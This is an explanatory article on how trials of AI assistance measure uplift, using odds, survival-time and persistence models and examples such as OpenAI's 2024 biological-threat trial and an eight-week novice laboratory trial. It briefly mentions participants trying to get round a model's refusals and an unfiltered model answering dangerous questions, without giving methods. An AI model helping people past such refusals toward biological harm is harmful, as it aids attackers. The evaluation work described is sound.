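# Measuring how much easier AI makes a task, rather than whether people succeed

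## What is an AI assistance trial, and what can it count?

An AI assistance trial is an experiment that randomly gives some participants access to an AI system and compares them with participants who don't have it. Researchers have run such trials in medicine, law, education, software and biology. Many test whether AI makes people better at their work. Others test whether it could help someone do harm, for instance by helping a person with little training develop a biological weapon. AI companies and governments increasingly use the results when deciding whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs.

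Most trials report a success rate, which is the share of participants who finish a task to a set standard within the time allowed. Researchers can also record how long people take, how they deal with mistakes, how hard the work feels and whether they keep going. A trial's result can depend on which measure researchers use, and this choice matters most when the person getting help intends to cause harm.

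### Why test people as well as models

The cheaper way to evaluate an AI system is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers put to the model alone. For some years, biology benchmarks were reassuring because a model that knew less than the experts probably had little to offer an attacker. They no longer give that reassurance. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and that AI systems now beat experts on most biology benchmarks. But a high score does not show that a model would help an attacker, who still has to ask it the right questions, recognise a wrong answer and do the work.

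A medical trial illustrates how much worse people can do with an AI model than the model does alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of an illness and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and people using whatever they would normally use at home did better. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Users also failed to include the models' correct suggestions in their final answers.

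Those were models from 2024. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* and found that people without biology training were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it on computer-based biology problems. Yet the models alone often did better than the people using them. In both experiments, then, a model's own score overstated what its users achieved, and the score gave no way to predict by how much. METR cautions, however, that a trial measures the model and the user's skill with it together, so participants who are slow to learn the tool may make it look weaker than it would be with practised users.

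### The vocabulary of a trial

Random assignment means that chance decides who gets the AI, so the two groups are alike on average in everything except access. If people chose for themselves, more motivated or able people might choose the AI more often, and a researcher could not separate the effect of their motivation or ability from the effect of the tool.

The control group does the task without the AI, usually with the tools its members already had, such as a search engine. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run these randomised controlled trials (RCTs). The interviewees described control groups with basic internet search, other software, and even human experts to consult. The same AI will look more useful when compared with a poor alternative than with a good one.

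Uplift is how much access to AI changes what people can do, compared with using the tools they already had. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement, and some organisations use it only for help to bad actors. Uplift can be zero or negative, as it was when Bean and colleagues asked people to name a medical condition.

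A novice is someone with little or no experience of the task, who may have experience of other things. Zhang and colleagues counted people with little to no experience of complex biological experiments, some of whom had worked on testing language models. In their eight-week laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) set the limit at two weeks of earlier hands-on work with the main techniques. Neither definition is limited to people new to both biology and AI.

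An endpoint is an outcome that a trial counts. Researchers name the primary endpoint in advance as the main test, and the other endpoints are secondary. The terms come from medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* treats primary endpoints as the basis for concluding that a study has met its objectives. Secondary endpoints can support the main result or show further effects.

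Researchers name one primary endpoint before a trial because testing many outcomes makes false alarms likely. If an AI system has no effect and researchers test twenty independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers who pick their primary endpoint afterwards can therefore often find something to report even when the AI has no effect. However, researchers normally recruit enough people to detect a change in the primary endpoint, and the sample may be too small to detect changes in other outcomes. If success is primary and persistence is secondary, the trial can easily miss a real change in persistence.

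### Five things to count

In a hypothetical trial, 200 people each have a dripping tap and a free weekend to fix it. All of them have the internet, and half, chosen at random, also have a chatbot. The figures that follow are invented.

By Sunday night, 70 taps in each group have stopped dripping, so the chatbot made no difference to the success rate.

Time to completion is how long a participant takes to finish, with a rule for how to count those who never do. Here, participants who finished typically took two hours with the chatbot and three hours without it.

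Error recovery means noticing a mistake, finding its cause and correcting it. Suppose half of each group fitted a washer of the wrong size. The chatbot made recovery harder if people without it suspected the washer as soon as the leak came back, while people with it trusted the size it had given them and spent an hour looking for some other fault.

Perceived effort is how hard participants say the task was, usually on a rating scale. The chatbot users rated the task's difficulty 4 out of 10, and the others rated it 6.

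Persistence is continuing to work on a task after difficulty or failure when free to stop. In each group, 30 people still had a dripping tap on Sunday night. By Saturday lunchtime, 25 of the 30 without the chatbot had given up and called a plumber, compared with only 10 of the 30 with it. The other 20 chatbot users were still trying to fix the tap.

A researcher who counted only dry taps would report that the chatbot had no effect. But if everybody had a second weekend, some of those twenty would probably finish, and the difference in persistence would become a difference in success. Several practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted richer measurement of this general kind. One proposed using multiple indicators for different aspects of performance, and others suggested measuring the parts of a long task separately.

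### OpenAI's trial of January 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an early trial of AI and biological weapons, recorded several measures at once. It tested whether the company's model GPT-4 gave people better access to dangerous information than the internet already did. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the results are of little use for judging current systems, but the trial's design is still instructive.

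OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Everyone then wrote answers to five research tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon, but did no laboratory work. The tasks concerned different biological agents so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan.

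Graders who did not know which answers had involved GPT-4 scored each one from 1 to 10 on three scales. Accuracy meant including the key steps, completeness meant including the necessary detail, and innovation meant finding new approaches. OpenAI also used its records to measure how long participants spent on each task, and asked them to rate the task's difficulty from 1 to 10.

With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students, and completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. Innovation scores were low everywhere. Tasks took roughly 20 to 30 minutes each, and OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-4 saved time. It also found no significant difference or clear trend in how difficult participants rated the tasks.

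Whether the difference in accuracy counted as significant depended partly on how many comparisons OpenAI made. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of people make fifty comparisons. OpenAI guarded against false alarms with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. If the correction covered all fifty, a result was significant only if chance alone would produce it less than once in a thousand trials. OpenAI notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed that measure alone. A trial with total accuracy as its single primary endpoint would therefore have reported an effect from the same data, though a trial has to choose its endpoint before seeing the results.

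The completeness gain is harder to interpret, because OpenAI could not tell whether people with GPT-4 knew more or only wrote more down. Language models write at length, while people searching the web may leave out details they found. The experts and students also used different versions of GPT-4, so the gap between them does not show that experts gain more from AI. The experts had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get round its refusals. That effort may also have hidden some time savings.

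The flat results on time and difficulty are weak evidence of no effect, because with about 25 people in each half of each group, OpenAI could detect only very large differences. The trial does show that researchers can measure quality, time and perceived effort in the same sitting with little extra trouble.

It could not do the same for persistence. Participants worked in supervised sessions of up to five hours. OpenAI paid them, and it took away the experts' phones and monitored them in person at a secure site. Ninety-eight of the hundred finished, so there were almost no dropouts for an AI system to prevent. The median time was about three hours in both groups. The tasks also gave participants little reason to quit. Those who wrote a bad answer did not see an experiment fail and simply went on to the next question, so the trial could measure little about error recovery either. Someone working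 alone on such a project might face months of failure with no supervisor, wage or fixed end, and could stop on any day.

### Leaving a trial and giving up on a task

A longer trial gives people more opportunity to drop out of the study or give up on the task. Dropping out means leaving the trial before it ends, while giving up means choosing to abandon the task itself. Someone with a dripping tap who stops answering the researchers' messages has dropped out, but may still have fixed the tap. If they call a plumber instead and then fill in every questionnaire, they have given up without dropping out.

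Trials of internet health programmes have a related problem. Eysenbach (2005), in *The Law of Attrition*, observed that in any such trial a substantial proportion of people leave before the end or stop using the programme, and he called for a science of both. *Attrition Revisited*, on a web-based alcohol trial, explains why researchers should distinguish the two. If people stop using the programme, the trial underestimates what it could do for those who persevere, whereas if they stop supplying data, its effect on them is unknown. Neither is quite the same as giving up on a task, since someone can stop using a chatbot and continue the task with help from a video.

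Trials of AI assistance can blur these distinctions even when they are run properly. Hong and colleagues counted 25 of their 153 participants as not having completed the work because they had left early or missed too many sessions. This is sensible when measuring a success rate, because it stops researchers from leaving out failures. But it also treats a student who had a timetable clash the same as one who had given up on the task as hopeless. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends exit interviews and a comparison of withdrawals between groups, which would recover some of the information about why participants left.

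Pay is a further complication because it gives people in both groups a reason to stay that has nothing to do with the task. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and a long trial could hardly recruit people otherwise. More broadly, Paskov and colleagues point out that volunteers standing in for attackers differ from them systematically in motives, incentives and constraints.

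Whether this matters depends on why harmful projects fail. For a project that takes months, the chance that someone succeeds is the chance that they keep at it long enough, multiplied by the chance that they succeed if they do. A trial that pays people to stay holds the first number close to one and estimates the second. Suppose a thousand people start, fifty persist, and one in ten of those succeeds, for a total of five. If AI keeps another fifty equally able people going but leaves the one in ten unchanged, the total doubles to ten, but the success rate among paid participants in a trial would stay the same.

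If harmful projects often end because people give up, a success rate among participants who are paid to stay may measure the wrong thing. Whether projects often end that way is a historical question, and OpenAI has offered a different explanation for why bioterrorism is rare. It found that dangerous information is easy to get online, and suggested that the rarity has more to do with how hard it is to get laboratory access or expertise. If that is the main reason, the usual success rate is close to the right thing to count, provided the task is realistic.

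## What does it mean for AI to make a task easier?

Difficulty reduction is the fall in the time, attempts, effort or resolve a person needs to reach a given chance of finishing a task. In the hypothetical trial on fixing dripping taps, the chatbot made the job easier by saving time and keeping people trying, even though it did not change the success rate.

Researchers can measure how much easier AI makes a task by calculating how much it changes the odds of success, or how much time or effort it saves. They can also model how often people succeed on each attempt and how often they quit after a failure. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same AI system, mainly because they differ in how they account for people who fail.

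### A shift in the odds

A student who gets a question wrong may be weak, or the question may be hard. Item response theory, the statistics of test questions, separates these explanations by placing people and questions on one scale. Its simplest version is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − d

where P is the chance that a person of ability a correctly answers a question of difficulty d. The fraction P / (1 − P) is the odds of success, so an 80% chance means odds of 4, or four successes for every failure. The natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

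If AI lowers the difficulty of a task by some amount, the log-odds of success rise by the same amount, which multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Raising the person's ability by that amount would have the same effect, because the log-odds depend only on the gap between ability (a) and difficulty (d). The distinction starts to matter if the person loses access to the AI.

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 55.3% of people without AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 68.8% of people with it. The difference could be chance, but if it is real, AI raised the odds of success from 1.24 to 2.21, a factor of about 1.78. The trial's main outcome was completing a sequence of three tasks, which only 6.6% of people did without AI. Raising those odds by the same factor would bring the success rate to about 11.2%.

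The same reduction in difficulty therefore raises the success rate by 13.5 percentage points on the easier task and 4.6 on the harder one. In a group of 77 people, 4.6 points is three or four extra successes, which a trial could easily miss. In relative terms, however, the success rate grows more on the harder task, by about 70% compared with about 25% on the easier one. A reader who sees only percentage points, or only ratios, may conclude that AI helped much more with one task than the other, even though it reduced the difficulty of both equally.

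This approach assumes that AI shifts the log-odds equally for everyone. Even when it does, a calculation from group averages understates the shift if people differ in ability. Suppose half of a group has a 20% chance of success and the other half has an 80% chance, and AI multiplies everyone's odds by 4. The two chances rise to 50% and 94%, so the group's success rate rises from 50% to 72%, which is only a 2.6-fold increase in its odds. Hong and colleagues allowed for this in a later analysis by fitting a model of log-odds with separate terms for each task and for each participant's skill.

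The odds of success also depend on when the trial ends. Someone who finished on the first day counts the same as someone who finished on the last, and someone who was close to finishing counts the same as someone who had left.

### The time people need

Let T be the time a person takes to finish a task. The survival curve is

S(t) = P(T > t)

or the share of people who have not finished by time t. The name comes from medicine, where the event is often a death. Here the event is success, so AI that saves time makes the curve fall sooner. A researcher can read off the time by which half the group has finished, and see how much earlier it comes with AI.

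An average is harder to get, because some people never finish. As *An application of restricted mean survival time in a competing risks setting* explains, researchers can estimate the ordinary mean without extrapolating only if the curve reaches zero while they are still watching. The usual solution is the restricted mean, which Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, define as

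μ = E[min(T, t\*)] = the area under S(t) from 0 to t\*

where t\* is a cutoff. In practice this is the average time to success, with anyone who has not succeeded by the cutoff counted as having taken exactly that long.

Suppose five people work without AI. Three finish, after 2, 4 and 6 hours, and two never do. With a cutoff of ten hours, the restricted mean is (2 + 4 + 6 + 10 + 10) / 5, or 6.4 hours. Five similar people work with AI, and four finish, after 2, 4, 6 and 9 hours. Their restricted mean is 6.2 hours, slightly better. But the average among people who finished makes the AI look like a hindrance. It rises from 4 hours to 5.25, only because the AI helped a slow person who would otherwise never have finished.

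The size of the benefit depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of eight hours, the two groups have the same restricted mean because the fourth AI user is still working at that point. With a cutoff of twenty hours, the difference is 2.2 hours. Royston and Parmar therefore want researchers to state their cutoff, and suggest also examining the effect over a range of other cutoffs.

Medical trials more often report a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which the event happens among people to whom it has not yet happened. A single ratio makes sense only if the treatment multiplies that rate by roughly the same factor throughout, an assumption the restricted mean does not require. Royston and Parmar give the example of surgery that breaks this assumption because it causes some early deaths but helps the survivors live longer. An AI system that speeds up planning but not the hands-on work would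 also break it.

Another difficulty is censoring, which happens when researchers know only that someone had not finished by a certain time, for example because the trial ended or the person left. The standard way to draw the curve, the Kaplan-Meier method, counts such people up to that time and then leaves them out. This in effect assumes that they would have done as well as the people who stayed.

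That assumption is reasonable for someone who moved to another city, but not for someone who left because the task seemed hopeless. In the group without AI, suppose one of the two people who never finish leaves after five hours, and the researchers censor that person. When somebody finishes at six hours, only two people are still under observation, so the curve drops from 60% to 30% instead of 40%. The restricted mean falls from 6.4 hours to 6.0. The group without AI now appears faster than the group with it because a person who would never have finished was censored.

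Researchers can avoid this by counting people known to have given up as never finishing, and censoring only those who left for unrelated reasons. Hong and colleagues, who found that people with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, censored everyone who dropped out. Their result therefore estimates the time AI would have saved if everybody had stayed. That is useful to know, but it leaves out any effect AI has by keeping people from leaving.

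### Effort in place of time

Time is also an imperfect measure of effort. Two people may each take a week to finish a task, one working every evening and the other waiting for a delivery. Computer security researchers faced this problem in the early 1990s, when official rankings of secure systems graded how developers had designed and built them. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) objected in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* that a higher grade did not guarantee better resistance to attack.

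They borrowed an idea from reliability engineering, which measures how long a machine runs before it fails. A system that nobody attacks can go without a breach indefinitely, so they proposed to measure the attacker's effort and not the time. Effort would include money, hours, experience and ability, and could take in study done beforehand on some other system. If E is the effort that the next breach requires, the security of the system is

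R(e) = P(E > e)

This is a survival curve with effort on the horizontal axis. The curve falls more slowly for a more secure system. For any other kind of task, AI reduces the difficulty if it makes the curve fall faster.

In the simplest case, every attempt has the same chance p of success, whatever happened before. The chance that the first n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ, and success takes 1/p attempts on average. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.3 cuts the average from 5 attempts to about 3.3.

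Littlewood and colleagues doubted that real attackers would fit this pattern. Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, which would make later attempts less likely to work, but they also learn from failure, which would have the opposite effect. The two effects might roughly cancel out, but nobody had the data to check. The curve might also level off above zero, in which case an attacker could spend unlimited effort and still might never get in.

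They separated the question of how likely a breach is for a given amount of effort from the question of how much effort attackers put in over time. They worked only on the first, partly because information about attackers' effort is hard to get. They expected attackers to abandon a line of attack once its possibilities seemed exhausted. They also asked what rule an attacker would use to decide when to stop, but did not answer this.

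Some of the same researchers then ran a pilot experiment, described in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993). With the system owner's cooperation, they invited computer engineering students at Chalmers University in Sweden to break into a network of 22 workstations that other people were using normally. The students were to report the time and resources they spent, what they achieved and what it was worth to them.

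The experiment produced a good deal of evidence about quitting. Twenty-two students came to the briefing, but only 13 submitted a report of an attack or a breach, and almost half of the reports arrived in the first days. The researchers had set no end date because a deadline might have changed how the students behaved. After about five weeks, so little was happening that they announced an end date three weeks away, hoping to revive interest. Most of the students they consulted afterwards said that their own interest had driven them and that the points and the prize had made no difference. Some had stopped because they had already taken control of the central server, which they found disappointingly easy.

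Only the six students who had done the most came to the final meeting, so the researchers could not ask the others why they had done so little. Any study of why people give up is likely to have this problem, because those who give up are the hardest to reach.

Effort was hard to measure. Students often reported their time at the keyboard but not their time spent thinking. They worked on several attacks at once and could not say how many hours went to each. Many used programs that other people had written, and Olovsson and colleagues did not see how to convert such help into hours of work. AI assistance raises the same problem. A researcher can avoid it by counting only the person's own effort, since that is what AI is supposed to save.

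*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses data from experiments of this kind to describe how an attack unfolds. In one experiment, according to the companion paper *Security intrusion process* (1997), undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while researchers continuously recorded their activity. Jonsson and Olovsson hypothesized that an attack has three phases. Breaches are rare and mostly due to luck in the learning phase, considerably more likely in the standard attack phase, and rare again in the innovative phase. During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as happens when the chance of success per hour stays constant.

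There is some support for a constant chance of success, but only for the middle of the process and only among students with a background in computing. A novice may spend most of a project in the learning phase. Also, the time between two breaches can be measured only for people who achieved both, so these times contain little information about people who quit early.

Later work in this tradition moved further from studying attackers themselves. In *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche mapped a system's vulnerabilities as a graph and used it to calculate how difficult an attack would be. This method is convenient for monitoring a system, but it cannot show how much difficulty an attacker will tolerate.

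### A model with quitting

A simple model can include both the difficulty of a task and a person's willingness to keep trying. In the model, a person must complete several steps of a project in order. Each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p. After each failure, the person quits for good with probability q, and otherwise tries again.

Let s be the chance of eventually passing a step. A person either succeeds at once, or fails, decides not to quit, and is back in the original position. Therefore

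s = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)s

which rearranges to

s = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

A project with six equal steps is finished with probability s⁶.

Take p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, so that someone who never succeeded would quit after ten failures on average. The chance of passing a step is 71%, and the chance of finishing all six is 13%. Suppose AI halves q to 0.05, perhaps because it always has another suggestion, but doesn't make any attempt more likely to work. The chance of passing a step rises to 83%, and the chance of finishing to 33%. If AI instead raises p to 0.3 and leaves q unchanged, the chance of finishing is 28%. In this example, help that only keeps people going raises the chance of finishing more than help that makes each attempt 50% more likely to succeed.

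The reason is clearer in terms of odds. The odds of passing a step are the odds of succeeding on a single attempt, divided by q. Halving q therefore doubles the odds of passing, while raising p from 0.2 to 0.3 multiplies them by only 1.7. To double them, p would have to rise to one third.

If the same people were in a trial where nobody could quit and each had thirty attempts in total, 57% would pass all six steps with p = 0.2. An AI system that raised p to 0.3 would increase this to 92%, but one that only halved q would not change the pass rate, because nobody in this trial can quit.

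| | Chance of success per attempt (p) | Chance of quitting after a failure (q) | Finish when free to quit, with no limit on attempts | Finish within 30 attempts when nobody can quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.2 | 0.1 | 13% | 57% |
| AI makes people less likely to quit | 0.2 | 0.05 | 33% | 57% |
| AI makes each attempt more likely to work | 0.3 | 0.1 | 28% | 92% |

Recording time would not reveal a change in q, because people who cannot quit need 30 attempts on average to complete six steps when p is 0.2, whatever q would have been outside the trial. Researchers can detect such a change only by letting people quit.

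In this model, it can also matter who makes the attempts. If a task has one step and a constant p, ten people who try once each are just as likely to produce a success as one person who tries ten times. Littlewood and colleagues noticed that their simplest assumptions implied this, and questioned whether it was reasonable. For a project with six steps, it is clearly wrong unless people hand their work on to each other, because when someone quits at the fifth step, the four finished steps are usually wasted.

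### Where the model breaks

The percentages in the table depend on assumptions, some of which favour persistence. The figures for people who are free to quit allow unlimited attempts. If everyone must stop after thirty attempts but can still quit sooner, about 12% finish without AI. Halving q raises this to 25% and raising p to 0.3 raises it to 28%, so raising p now helps more, which reverses the order in the table. A deadline rules out some of the extra attempts that persistent people would make, so persistence helps less on a project that has to be ready by a certain date, or before money runs out, than on one with no end date.

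Real steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose five steps have a p of 0.3 and the sixth has a p of 0.02, with q at 0.1 throughout. About 6% of people finish. If AI raises p to 0.4 on all five easy steps, only 8% finish, whereas doubling p on the hard step raises the share to 10%. An AI system could therefore perform impressively on most of a project and barely change the number of people who complete it. Halving q at every step would raise the share to 17%, mainly because people fail most often on the hard step and so have the most chances to quit there.

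Persistence helps even more when people learn from their failed attempts. For example, each of the first five attempts at a step might have a 10% chance of success, and every later attempt a 40% chance. If people have a 10% chance of quitting after each failed attempt (q = 0.1), 7% of them finish six such steps. If q is 0.05, 26% do, because more of them stay long enough to become good at it. If people instead try their best ideas first, later attempts are less likely to succeed, so persistence helps less.

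The value of q probably isn't fixed either. People may quit more readily after a tenth failure than after a first, or less readily because they have already put in so much. The kind of failure may also matter. An attempt that nearly worked is encouraging, so AI could lower q by improving people's attempts, even if no more of them succeed. AI could also raise q by truthfully telling someone that their plan won't work. If p and q move together, a researcher can't take p from a trial with paid participants, guess q for people working alone, and expect the combination to be right.

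The most serious weakness is the model's assumption that everyone has some chance of success on every attempt, which implies that anybody who never quits will eventually finish. Littlewood and colleagues allowed for a curve that never reaches zero because this assumption may be false. A person may lack equipment or understanding that further attempts won't supply. If half the people lack something they need at just one of the six steps, the share who finish drops from 13% to under 7%, and halving q raises it to about 17%. Halving q still multiplies the number of successes by two and a half, but only among people who already had some chance of finishing. For the other half, p is zero at that step, and AI can help them finish only by supplying what they lack.

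## What does a success rate miss?

Hong and colleagues tested in a laboratory whether AI can supply what novices lack. Their trial is the largest and longest of AI assistance for beginners doing hands-on biology. People with AI reached the main goal no more often than people without it, but most of the other measures leaned in AI's favour. The trial shows what a success rate can leave out, and also why researchers have good reasons to rely on one.

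### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The trial ran from late June to late August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, the research nonprofit that organised it, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions, a total of 156 hours.

People with AI could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. People without AI could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but could not post questions or message anyone. Both groups had four hours of training in using AI before they learned which group they were in. Four people in the group without AI later admitted to using it occasionally, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

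The first of the five tasks was a warm-up in pipetting, or measuring out tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The fifth was measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Together the tasks stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the researchers kept them separate and used low-risk materials throughout.

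Participants received a goal for each task and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions. They had to work out a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as many times as they liked. Scientists then tested the samples against a set standard, without knowing which group each sample came from.

The primary endpoint was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI managed this, compared with five of the 76 without it.

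| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Status in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded at all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | Primary endpoint |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | Secondary endpoint |
| Succeeded at molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | Secondary endpoint |
| Succeeded at virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | Secondary endpoint |
| Succeeded at RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | Secondary endpoint |
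| Average time to succeed at cell culture | 33.3 days | 39.3 days | Exploratory |
| Typical number of attempts to succeed at cell culture | 3 | 4 | Exploratory |
| Steps that a larger share of this group reached | 21 of 22 | 1 of 22 | Exploratory |
| Effort rating in the last week | 5.1 | 5.4 | Exploratory |
| Frustration rating in the last week | 4.1 | 4.5 | Exploratory |
| People below the attendance threshold | 13 | 12 | Not an endpoint |

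The difference is clearest in cell culture. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time (P = 0.059), just above the usual 5% threshold. That figure comes from a one-sided test for a benefit, and would roughly double in a two-sided test that also allowed for AI doing harm.

AI multiplied the odds of success at cell culture by about 1.78. Scoring one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning was associated with about 1.91 times the odds. Having AI therefore made roughly as much difference on this task as being noticeably better at reasoning, though both estimates are uncertain.

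The gap at cell culture was wider among people who attended at least 35 sessions, of whom 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). This comparison can mislead because it selects people by their attendance after random assignment. If access to AI had kept weaker participants attending, for example, it would have lowered the AI group's success rate. There is little sign of that here, since almost equal numbers in the two groups attended fewer than 35 sessions, and two of those people in each group still succeeded at cell culture.

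The attendance figures also show no sign that AI kept people coming to the laboratory. But participants were paid by the hour and attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, so AI had few absences to prevent. Two of the 13 people in the AI group who fell below the threshold left within 48 hours, before opening the AI tools.

The average times are restricted means with a cutoff of 53 days. Because participants worked on several tasks at once, these times reflect how they divided their attention as well as how fast they worked. The ratings come from a standard workload questionnaire, and the two groups gave nearly the same answers throughout. In the first week, both rated their effort at 5.7 and their frustration at 5.1.

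### Too few successes to compare

The primary endpoint had a floor effect, which is the loss of information when almost nobody in either group succeeds. When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 14 and 31 people. In fact, five people succeeded without AI and four with it. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%.

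With so few successes, luck can determine which group has the higher success rate. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate. The AI group would have needed 13 successes in total for a statistically significant lead over the five without AI.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Under the planners' assumptions, about 75 people in each group gave 90% power. But only 6.6% of people without AI succeeded. Using that rate, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to 12.3%. It had 73% power to detect a tripling.

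A standard approximation shows why a low success rate does so much damage. To have 90% power with a one-sided 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = 8.56 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

people, where p₀ is the success rate without AI and p₁ is the rate with it. The top of the fraction measures how much the results vary by chance, and the bottom is the square of the gap between the groups. If half of people succeed without AI, doubling the odds raises the rate to 66.7%, and detecting this takes about 146 people in each group. If 6.6% succeed without AI, detecting the same doubling takes about 437. Chance variation is smaller near the floor, but the gap shrinks by more.

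A trial of that size would be hard to run. This one cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year to set up, according to METR, one of whose researchers helped to run it. METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, because most of the costs are fixed.

What the result rules out depends on whether the difference is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 points in favour of the AI group, which excludes the 21.6-point gain that the planners had assumed. As a ratio, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the planners' assumed ratio of 2.15. The trial therefore does not rule out that AI doubled a small number of successes. Active Site concludes with some confidence that there was no large effect, but the trial supports this much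 better for percentage points than for ratios. For misuse, the ratio may matter more, because twice as many successful attackers could do about twice as much harm, however rare they are.

The planners were also wrong about where AI would help. It helped more with cell culture than with molecular cloning, although they had expected it to raise success at cloning from 58.5% to 85.5%, the largest gain on any core task, and to make little difference to cell culture. Cloning required the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend specific materials, and they often got these wrong. People with AI made their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

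Measuring time instead of success would not have helped with the primary endpoint, which was completing all three core tasks. The average time was 52.0 days with AI and 51.9 days without it. Nearly everyone failed and was counted as having taken the maximum of 53 days, so the two averages had almost no room to differ. Time is more informative than success when many people finish at different speeds, as they did with cell culture.

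### Combining the tasks

Hong and colleagues tried to recover some information by analysing all five tasks together. Their model adds an effect of AI on each task to the log-odds model used for test questions. It uses partial pooling, which assumes that the five effects are related, so results on one task also influence the estimates for the others. The estimate for a task with few successes moves closer to the average for all tasks.

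For a hypothetical "typical" task of this kind, the model estimates that AI makes success 1.42 times as likely. If the model is right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% chance that it is above 1. AI may therefore have no effect or even do some harm, but a threefold improvement is unlikely.

The model's estimate for completing all three core tasks is 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35), which is lower than the "typical" figure of 1.42. An increase by a factor of 1.32 would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 8.7%. The 1.42 figure also can't apply to every task. About 78% of people without AI passed the pipetting test, so even if AI had made everyone pass, the rate would have risen by a factor of only 1.29.

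The observed ratio for the core tasks was 0.79, an apparent disadvantage for the AI group. The model instead estimates a probable advantage because it also uses the other results, especially those from cell culture, where many people succeeded and AI seemed to help. This is reasonable if AI helps with hard tasks in much the same way as with easy ones. The cloning results are a reason to doubt that, because cloning was one of the hardest tasks and the only one on which the AI group did worse. If AI helps least where people most often fail, an average over all the tasks will overstate how much it helps anyone reach the end.

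Hong and colleagues carried out this analysis after seeing how few people succeeded. They fitted four versions of the model, which gave broadly similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks. The pooled agreement makes it less likely that the overall result depends on one convenient choice of model, though all four versions used data from the same 153 people.

### Counting steps

Another way to learn from people who fail is to record how far they got. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, from starting a task to meeting its final standard. The share of people who reached each step was larger in the AI group, except at the last step of molecular cloning.

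The AI group's lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are not independent. Nobody can reach the fifth step of a task without passing the first four, so an early lead tends to last to the end. If the steps were independent and AI had no effect, the AI group would lead at 21 or more of them about once in 180,000 trials. If every step within a task followed the first one, there would in effect be only four results, one per task, and all four would favour AI by chance one time in sixteen. That chance would be higher if the same able people did well on every task.

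Hong and colleagues therefore also used a model that treats each person's furthest step as a single result. For each task, it takes the form

ln(odds of reaching step k or beyond) = cₖ + b

where cₖ reflects how hard it is to get as far as step k, and b is added only for people with AI. AI then multiplies the odds of getting past any given point by the same factor, eᵇ. The probability that this factor was above 1, meaning that AI helped, ranged from 80.9% to 96.4% across the four tasks.

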